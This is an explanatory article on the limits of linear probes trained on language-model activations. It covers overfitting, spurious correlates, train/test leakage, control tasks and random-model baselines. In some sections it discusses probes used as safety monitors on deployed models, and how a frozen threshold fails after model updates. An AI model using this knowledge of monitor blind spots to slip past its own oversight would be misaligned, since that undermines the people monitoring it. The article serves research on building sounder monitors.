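# Limitations of linear probes: spurious correlations, overfitting in high dimensions, and transfer across fine-tuning and checkpoints

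## What is a linear probe, and what does a high score show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a statement is true or a request to a chatbot is harmful. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its training data, the internal activity contains some signal that correlates with the property. Researchers use probes to study what language models represent, and AI companies use them to monitor deployed models.

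### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so every token position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token position is an activation.

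Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, each of which produces an activation of 2,304 numbers for every token. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,300 activations, and anyone building a probe has to choose which to use. Many people use activations from the last token of the prompt. In models of this kind, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can draw on the whole prompt.

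### Making a probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Each probe used up to 1,000 labelled prompts, half of them positive where the source allowed, split 70% for training and 30% for testing. Duan removed exact duplicates and kept prompts that shared a template on the same side of the split, since near copies of training examples would inflate the test result. Duan then ran every prompt through the model, recorded the residual stream at the final token at six layers, and fit separate probes for each layer. Duan used the test prompts only to score the finished probes.

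A linear probe gives an activation x the score

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where d is the length of the activation, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it. Training a probe means choosing w and b, and most work does this in one of two ways.

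Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

It then searches for the w and b that make the cross-entropy loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A positive example with p = 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights.

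The difference-of-means probe needs no search at all. Its direction is the mean activation of the positive class minus the mean activation of the negative class:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The natural boundary lies halfway between the two means, which gives b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the positive examples are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative examples are (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so w = (3, 0) and b = −7.5. A new activation (3, 4) scores 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 and is classified as positive. The second number doesn't affect the score because it has the same mean in both classes.

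Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this method mass-mean probing. When the test data is of the same kind as the training data, they also use a corrected direction, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each class. In their experiments on true and false statements, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression.

### AUROC and the threshold

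A probe's score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold above which the probe flags an example. Recall is the share of positive examples above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare probes without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (Klontzas, Groot Lipman et al., 2025, *ESR Essentials*). A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

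The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while the deployed probe fails. For example, suppose a probe with a threshold of 1.8 scores four harmful and four benign prompts, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of the 16 harmful-benign pairs. The AUROC is then 15/16, or about 0.94. If a change to the model shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the probe can misclassify prompts that it classified correctly before because the threshold is still 1.8.

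| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | −2.0, −1.0, 0.0, 1.5 | 75% | 0% | 0.94 |
| All scores fall by 2.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −4.5, −3.5, −2.5, −1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.94 |
| All scores rise by 2.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.0 | 100% | 50% | 0.94 |

After the scores fall, the probe catches nothing, and after they rise, it flags half of the harmless traffic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes this point about guardrails whose operators set a threshold once and keep it when the model changes. Checking AUROC alone cannot reveal the problem. In this toy case, moving the threshold by the same 2.5 restores the original decisions, but the operator has to know that the scores have moved.

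### Where probes came from and what they do now

By 2015, researchers were training classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's output h, using softmax(Wh + b), which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The classes became easier to separate at nearly every step, even though the network was trained only on its final output.

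Li and Kim (2026) did the same kind of study on language models in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They fitted difference-of-means probes to sentences in 25 pretrained models. For a dataset of 2,000 sentences, they trained on 1,600 and tested on the other 400, and repeated this 100 times with different random samples. They also fitted probes to shuffled labels, and counted a result as a success only if the probes fitted to the true labels beat these by a clear margin.

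Monitoring is the newer use. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can add a lot. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to computation. Findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses to monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. Some recent monitors are not linear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Reflection AI, which scores every token with a small network that also keeps a memory of earlier tokens. Without the memory and the learned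 transformation of the activations, it reduces to a linear probe.

### Decodable, represented, used

Suppose a probe separates true from false statements about cities with 95% accuracy on held-out examples. People may take this result as support for any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim a high score can support is that the label is decodable, meaning that a linear formula recovers it most of the time from the activations for texts like those tested. A high score on a fair held-out test supports this claim directly.

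A stronger claim is that the model represents the property itself, such as truth. A high test score cannot establish this, because another feature may separate the same statements equally well. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, but it is also a likely string of words. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe for likely text would have done well on them. Li and Kim had the same problem with grammaticality, because grammatical sentences also tend to be plausible and probable. They reasoned that a probe for grammaticality should work on kinds of grammatical error absent from its training data, and should fail to separate sentences that differ only in something like plausibility. Their probes mostly did so, though they transferred only partially across languages.

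The strongest claim is that the model uses the property to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to label statements as true or false. They stored its activations for the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replacing one activation at a time with its stored counterpart. Some replacements, including those at the end of the sentence and its closing punctuation, pushed the answer from "false" towards "true", so the activations there influenced the answer. Marks and Tegmark then intervened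 along the directions their probes had found, and the difference-of-means directions affected the output most.

Which claim matters depends on how the probe is used. Monitoring requires only the weakest claim, as long as it holds for the monitored traffic. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes for detection, but they list evaluating a model's alignment as an inappropriate use.

### Why linear?

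A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, often scores higher, but it may compute part of the answer itself. Suppose a model's activations record two facts, A and B, each as +1 or −1, and the label says whether A and B agree. The positive points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates them. Both class means are (0, 0), so the difference-of-means direction vanishes, and the best linear probe classifies three of the four points correctly. A network with one hidden layer can classify all four correctly, but it does so by comparing A with B, which the model may never have done. A linear probe can do less of this computation itself, because it only compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

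Alain and Bengio had two further reasons for preferring linear probes. An image classifier ends in a linear layer, so the network ultimately needs the information in linearly separable form. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a bad score is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is fully present in the activations, as in the example with A and B, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a property.

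### Changes to the model under a probe

A probe is trained on activations from one version of a model, but models change often. A base model has finished pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries, so the layer computes with W + BA. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. A frozen probe is trained on one version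 of a model and applied unchanged to another.

A high probe score can mislead in three ways. The probe may have fitted noise if it has thousands of weights and far fewer training examples. It may respond to a spurious correlate, a feature that merely accompanies the property in the dataset. Or it may stop working once someone trains the model further.

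## Why can a probe fit labels that mean nothing?

A classifier overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't recur in new ones. A linear probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred labelled examples can usually fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips.

### Counting the labellings

The earlier example with facts A and B had four points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If each point can be positive or negative, there are 16 possible labellings. A straight line can separate the positives from the negatives in 14 of them. The two exceptions are the labellings that record whether A and B agree or disagree. So even in two dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of these four points.

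Cover's theorem, which the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965, gives the count for any number of points. Suppose n points lie in general position in d dimensions, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

N(n, d) = 2 · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d−1

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. The constant b in a probe's score frees the boundary from the origin, and this counts as one extra dimension. For four points in the plane, n = 4 and d = 3, so the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

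If n is at most d, the sum runs over every possible k and N equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. This also follows from linear algebra, because when the activations x₁, …, xₙ are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any values of yᵢ, including any pattern of +1 and −1. If n = 2d, half of the labellings are separable. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) shows that the change around n = 2d becomes a sharp step as d grows. This happens because the probability that a random labelling is separable equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 fair coin flips, and for large n the share of heads stays very close to one half. With d = 4,096, the probability that a random labelling is separable is above 99.99% for 7,800 examples and below 0.01% for 8,600.

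Now suppose we have 1,000 labelled prompts, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers, the size in many models with seven or eight billion parameters. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, or about 10³⁰¹, and a linear probe can fit every one of them perfectly. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the labels mean anything. Accuracy on held-out examples is much more informative. If the labels come from coin flips, nothing the probe learned helps with new examples, so its expected accuracy is 50%. On 1,000 held-out examples, its accuracy will be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

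Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) note in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* that the threshold at n = 2d doesn't depend on the distribution of the data, as long as the points span all d dimensions. If the points span fewer dimensions, that number replaces d. The threshold therefore applies to real activations too, even though they are not random points. Gerace and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to random labels on three standard image datasets, after passing the images through fixed transformations. The training losses were indistinguishable from the theoretical values for pure Gaussian noise.

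Perfect separation is also common with true labels. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The training set of CommonClaim, the hardest dataset, was separable at 24 of the 28 layers, yet the best probes trained with RAPTOR's own method reached only 72% to 75% accuracy on test examples, depending on the model.

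### A usable score from a mostly wrong direction

A probe can also do fairly well on held-out data while its direction w is mostly noise. The difference-of-means probe is the simplest example. Suppose the activations of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance δ apart. The probe's direction w is then the difference between the two sample means, each computed from n examples.

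Each coordinate of a sample mean has an error with variance 1/n, so each coordinate of the difference has an error with variance 2/n. Over d coordinates, the squared errors add up to about 2d/n. The true difference has squared length δ², however many dimensions there are. In high dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the estimated difference as √(δ² + 2d/n). The cosine of its angle θ with the true direction is then

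cos θ ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2d/n)

The class centres are only δ·cos θ apart along the estimated direction, while the spread within each class is still 1. With the boundary halfway between the centres, accuracy on new examples is Φ(δ·cos θ / 2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The training examples look better separated than this because their own noise helped determine the direction. Their class centres are √(δ² + 2d/n) apart along it, so training accuracy is about Φ(√(δ² + 2d/n) / 2).

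For d = 4,096 and δ = 4, these formulas give:

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 100% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 100% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 99% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 98% | 97% |
| True direction | 1.00 | 98% | 98% |

Training accuracy falls as the training set grows, because the probe fits less of the noise. With 100 examples per class, the probe reaches 79% accuracy on new examples, which shows that the classes do differ. But its direction is 66 degrees from the true one, and noise makes up 84% of its squared length. If two teams each trained such a probe on their own 100 examples per class, the cosine between their directions would be about 0.40², or 0.16. They might conclude they had found two different features, although both were estimating the same one.

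The probe's accuracy matters most when it is used to flag more inputs of the same kind. The direction matters more if someone adds it to the activations to change the model's behaviour, or applies the probe to a different kind of text, whose activations may shift along the noisy part of w.

This effect is weaker in real activations because they vary mostly along fewer directions than they have dimensions. Errors accumulate only over the directions with substantial variance. If there were 100 of these, each with variance 1, 100 examples per class would give a cosine of 0.94 and an accuracy of 97%. The error is as long as the true difference when n = 2d/δ². With δ = 4, this takes 512 examples per class for d = 4,096, but only 12 or 13 for an effective dimension of 100. Both δ and the effective dimension depend on the model, the layer and the property, so the number of dimensions in the activation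 isn't enough to determine the required sample size.

### Regularization

Logistic regression has another problem when the training set is separable. Suppose some w and b classify every training example correctly. Doubling both makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. A positive example adds 0.31 to the sum of losses when its score is 1, 0.13 when its score is 2, and 0.00005 when its score is 10. The loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the result depends on when the search stops.

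Regularization solves this by penalizing large weights. The usual ridge penalty adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. λ also affects the direction of w. When λ is very large, logistic regression approaches the difference-of-means direction, to which every example in a class contributes equally. When λ is close to zero and the data is separable, it approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary. The best λ usually lies between these extremes.

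Gao and colleagues measured how much the choice of λ matters. Their method, RAPTOR, is logistic regression with a ridge penalty. It tries 100 values of λ, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and refits the probe on the combined training and validation data. Across six models and six datasets, tuning λ raised test accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed λ. The gains came mostly from the harder tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on a hate-speech dataset rose from 69.8% to 77.0%, while accuracy on statements about cities was above 99% with or without tuning.

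They also tested whether the direction was stable. In 18 combinations of model and dataset, they dropped a random 20% of the training data, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times. The median cosine between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned λ, 0.81 with a fixed one, and 0.99 for the difference-of-means probe. Any two of these samples share most of their examples, which inflates the cosines. For a difference-of-means probe, even directions made of pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.8. The 0.99 is still well above that and corresponds to noise making up about 5% of the squared length. The difference-of-means probes were the most stable but were less accurate, by 4.0 points at the best layer.

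Gao and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the activations are Gaussian and n and d grow together. Accuracy depends on the ratio n/d, λ and the strength of the signal. The learned direction has a component of length α along the true direction and a component of length σ perpendicular to it, so its cosine with the true direction is α/√(α² + σ²). The cosine between two probes trained on independent samples is approximately the square of this value, as in the example with two teams. A well-chosen λ improves accuracy by making σ small relative to α.

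To test the theory on real activations, Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.90. This is weaker support than it seems, because each correlation covers only six training-set sizes, any two rising curves would correlate strongly, and they report the best result over the values of λ they tried. They also kept d fixed within each comparison, so the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of n/d from an effect of n alone. Accuracy was still rising with more data in the range they tested.

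### What a held-out test can miss

Held-out accuracy reveals overfitting only if the test examples are really new. Suppose 30% of the test prompts are near copies of training prompts, and each label is random, except that copies have the same label as their originals. A probe that has memorized its training set gets nearly all of the copies right and about half of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 65%, which looks like a modest success.

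The risk is greatest when one text yields many activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes probes trained on activations from sentences that a language model repeated over 50 turns. The 100 sentences gave 5,000 activations for each layer and dataset, but only 100 independent examples. If the activations were split at random, almost every test activation would have dozens of others from the same sentence in the training set, and a probe could score close to 100% on labels randomly assigned to the sentences. The researchers avoided this when choosing the regularization strength by holding out all 50 activations from one sentence at a time and training on the other 79 sentences in the training set.

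*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used the same precaution in testing whether a model represents paths it does not choose. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, text descriptions of small graphs with two possible routes. Each graph had 16 variants, made by renaming states, reordering rules and making similar changes, and Sion kept all variants of a graph together in either the training set or the test set. Some of the probes had to identify a particular state on a route from six candidates. They were right 80% to 93% of the time on the training graphs but only 24% to 31% of the time on new ones, where guessing gives 17%. If variants of the same graph had appeared in both sets, the test score would probably have been much closer to the training score.

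Keeping related examples on the same side of the split doesn't always lower accuracy. Gao and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with statements grouped by subject, so that no subject appeared on both sides. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, average accuracy at the best layer rose slightly, from 84.3% to 85.8%. But their method's lead over xRFM, a nonlinear alternative, shrank from 1.94 points to 0.01. This may be because a statement and its false counterpart are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so memorizing one makes the other harder to classify, and the effect is larger for some methods than others. Leakage between the two sides can change which method appears best, even when it doesn't inflate the scores.

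A stricter test holds out a whole type of situation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes probes tested on scenario types absent from their training data, which also makes it harder for a probe to rely on recurring settings.

Even a clean test set becomes unreliable if researchers use it to choose among many probes. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) has 1,024 places to train a probe. If the labels are coin flips, each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, but on 100 test items the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 1,024 independent probes would score about 66%. With 1,000 test items, the best would score about 55%, and the best of six probes on 100 items would score about 56%. Probes at neighbouring layers read similar activations, so their scores are correlated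 and the real inflation is usually smaller.

The remedy is to make every choice on a validation set and use the test set once. Gao and colleagues used 64% of each dataset for training, 16% to choose λ and the layer, and 20% for testing. The same rule applies to choosing the token position, prompt format and probe type, which researchers may do informally after seeing a few results.

Another check is to shuffle the labels, as Li and Kim did. *Examining Social Attribution* shuffles only the training labels. If a probe trained on these labels still scores above chance, something other than the link between activations and labels contributes to the score, such as an imbalance between the classes. The check catches selection effects only if the researcher repeats the entire procedure, including the search for the best layer or head. In the example with 1,024 probes, the best probe trained on shuffled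 labels would also reach about 66%.

Shuffling the labels, however, cannot detect near copies shared between the training and test data. It gives related training examples different labels, so recognizing them no longer helps the probe, and the score falls to chance whether or not the original split leaked. Control tasks avoid this problem by giving each item an arbitrary label that stays the same in the training and test data.

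### How many examples probes need in practice

In recent experiments, useful probes often needed far fewer training examples than an activation has dimensions. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. Each probe gave every token a linear score and combined the scores in a weighted average. The three tasks were detecting high-stakes situations, detecting replies that could harm a person, and judging whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 separate datasets, four to six for each task.

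Checkervarty considered a probe saturated once no further doubling of the training data raised the AUROC by more than 0.01. The half-gain size, estimated from a curve fitted to the results, is the number of examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The saturation points and AUROC losses below are for Gemma-3-27B-IT, with prompts that described the test data to the models writing the conversations.

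| Task | Saturation point | AUROC lost with 80 examples instead of 590 | Median half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 | 0.01–0.02 | 22 |
| Harmful replies | 110–350 | 0.01–0.06 | 22 |
| Following instructions | 350 to over 590 | 0.08–0.21 | 164 |

The instruction task needed several times as much data, but its individual parts were not much harder. When Checkervarty trained and tested on one kind of conversation at a time, the median half-gain size was 7 examples for the first two tasks and 11 for instructions. The difference was in how well probes transferred between kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instructions. A reply that refuses a harmless request and a reply that ignores a newly supplied document both fail to follow instructions, but training on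 one did little to help the probe detect the other. A team with a fixed budget should therefore cover every kind of case before collecting many examples of each.

The probes needed more labelled data than these numbers include. Checkervarty stopped training each probe based on its performance on a development set of 290 to 1,908 conversations, drawn from the same sources as the test data. Early stopping is a form of regularization, so the probes benefited from these examples without training on them. More synthetic data also couldn't fully close the gap with probes trained on the test distributions themselves. Those probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for probes trained with 590 synthetic high-stakes examples.

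Rare behaviours are harder to detect, since a developer may have thousands of examples of normal conduct and only a few of the behaviour itself. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that included many more negatives (1,750 ordinary emails in a spam task and 340 honest answers in a dishonesty-detection task). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

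The formula for the difference of means suggests why extra negatives help only modestly. With n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative examples, the squared error of the direction is d·(1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻). With five of each, the error is 0.4d. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2d, the same as with ten of each. Adding negatives doesn't reduce the d/n⁺ term, which comes from uncertainty about the positive class.

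Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number 10-fold or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated text. Some of the generated messages were very similar to each other, so the training set contained less information than its size suggested.

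The word "reliable" in Tyagi and Heimersheim's title needs some qualification. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for modern language models. They also measured performance on a balanced test set with many positives, which a developer with only a handful of cases would not have. That developer may be able to train a good probe but could not establish that it is good. If a probe's true recall is 90%, an estimate from ten held-out positives has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points.

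### False negatives from small samples

A small training set can also make a probe miss information that is present. In the difference-of-means example with ten items per class, the true direction would give 98% accuracy, but the estimated one gives 61%, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a small test set. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the model doesn't represent the property.

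Sion encountered this problem in a later experiment on the graph task, which tested whether the activations just before the model's answer revealed how the unchosen route would continue. The probe scored 47.9%, where chance was 50%. Sion had also included a positive control, a target that the probe should be able to find if it works at all. The probe had to pick out, from 12 candidates, a state associated with the chosen route, whose name appeared in the prompt. It scored 39.9% on this control, below the 80% that Sion had decided in advance was needed to interpret the main result.

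Part of the problem was the choice of layer. Sion had picked layer 56 because it scored best on the main task, but all the layers scored close to chance on that task, so the choice was essentially random. At layer 40, the same control reached 75.2%. This was still below the threshold, but accuracy on the control kept rising as the training set grew, so the other part of the problem was too little data. The probe in this study compares activations with representations of the candidates, so it is somewhat more complex than an ordinary linear probe, but a shortage of data can affect both.

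Sion then generated 3,000 more graphs, used the positive control to choose the layer on one set of them, and tested the probe on another. The probe now reached 88.6% on the control but still only 52.1% on the main task, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. Unlike the first result, this one limits how much such a probe could extract from these activations, although an effect of a few percentage points remains possible.

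## How can one separate what the probe learned from what the model represents?

A probe's accuracy on new examples depends on both the activations and the probe's training. If a probe labels nouns and verbs correctly, the model may have computed the grammatical role of each word. Alternatively, the activations may record only which word it is, and the probe may have learned from its labelled examples that "dog" is usually a noun. Belinkov points out that we can't tell whether an accuracy of 87.8% is high or low without something to compare it with.

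### Untrained models

By 2018, researchers were comparing the original probe with a new one trained on activations from a model with the same architecture but random weights, run on the same texts. The random model has learned nothing about language, so any accuracy above chance comes from input information that its layers happen to pass on, combined with what the probe learned from the labels.

A probe can learn a lot on its own. Suppose each word has its own random vector and the activation for a text is the average of its word vectors. The probe's score w·x is then the average of w·v over the words, where v is a word's vector. The probe in effect gives every word its own score, and it can learn from labelled film reviews that "dreadful" should score low. It works as a word-counting classifier, and the model contributes only a distinct vector for each word.

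*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found brain activity related to social emotions in a dead salmon. The test trains a probe on each of B randomized models and counts how many of these probes, k, score at least as high as the probe on the trained model. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so with 100 randomized models it can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01.

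In one experiment, linear probes classified the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes at every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test couldn't distinguish BERT from its randomized versions at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

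The baseline subtracts different things depending on which weights are random. A fully random model subtracts what a probe can get from the words alone. Keeping the trained word vectors also subtracts what the model learned about individual words, and leaves the contribution of the later layers. A third experiment used this second baseline with probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did clearly better by the end of the network.

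### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and changed the labels. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a collection of news text.

To build the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word, using the tag frequencies of the real data. They gave every occurrence of a word the same tag, in both the training and the test sentences. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run". They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences.

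ELMo cannot have encoded the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang drew them independently of its training. The probe can do well on new sentences only by identifying each word and outputting the tag that word had in the training data. For words not in the training data, it has to guess. Memorizing each word's tag would not have helped if Hewitt and Liang had instead shuffled the labels example by example.

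Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

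The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. A probe that can memorize random tags this well could also memorize the usual tag of each word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang then limited the size of the probes. A rank-10 linear probe compresses the activation to ten numbers and predicts the tag from those. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on the real task but by 7.2 points on the control task. The two small probes in the table each have 10,690 weights, not counting constants, yet the nonlinear one memorized far more. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights also helped in some settings. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 4.1. Methods like dropout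 are meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorized word labels carry over to the test sentences, so there may be little gap to narrow.

Linear probes aren't always selective. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words scored 89.0% on this task and 82.4% on its control, a selectivity of only 6.6. The control may have been easier because each word was randomly assigned one of only three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A hidden-layer probe scored 92.3% on the real task, which suggests some syntactic information was not linearly available, but it scored even higher on the control.

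Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. A probe on ELMo's second recurrent layer reached 96.6% accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags, compared with 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. By this measure, training seems to have added almost nothing. On the control task, however, the probe reached 65.2% on the second layer and 75.7% on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe there probably relied more on information about the word's role in the sentence.

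Researchers still use control tasks. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) reported 96% on real tags and 63% on control tags for a small nonlinear probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to regression by giving each short word sequence a random number as its target. No sequence appears in both the training and test data, so memorizing training targets does not improve the probe's test performance.

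Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. A probe can recall labels for words because words recur, but it cannot do this for most test sentences because they never occur in the training data. He describes an alternative in which researchers train the model itself on examples that all share one value of the property. The property is then useless for the model's task, but probes may still be able to predict it from the activations.

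### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. This is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p = 0.95.

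Bob also needs the probe. In the online version of the method, Alice never sends it. She sends a first block of labels without any model, and both of them train the same probe on that block. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

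where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Suppose there are 800 examples, each with one of two labels. One probe predicts a real property that is easy to find in the activations, and another predicts arbitrary labels that it must memorize. For simplicity, each probe gives the correct label the same probability for every example in a block.

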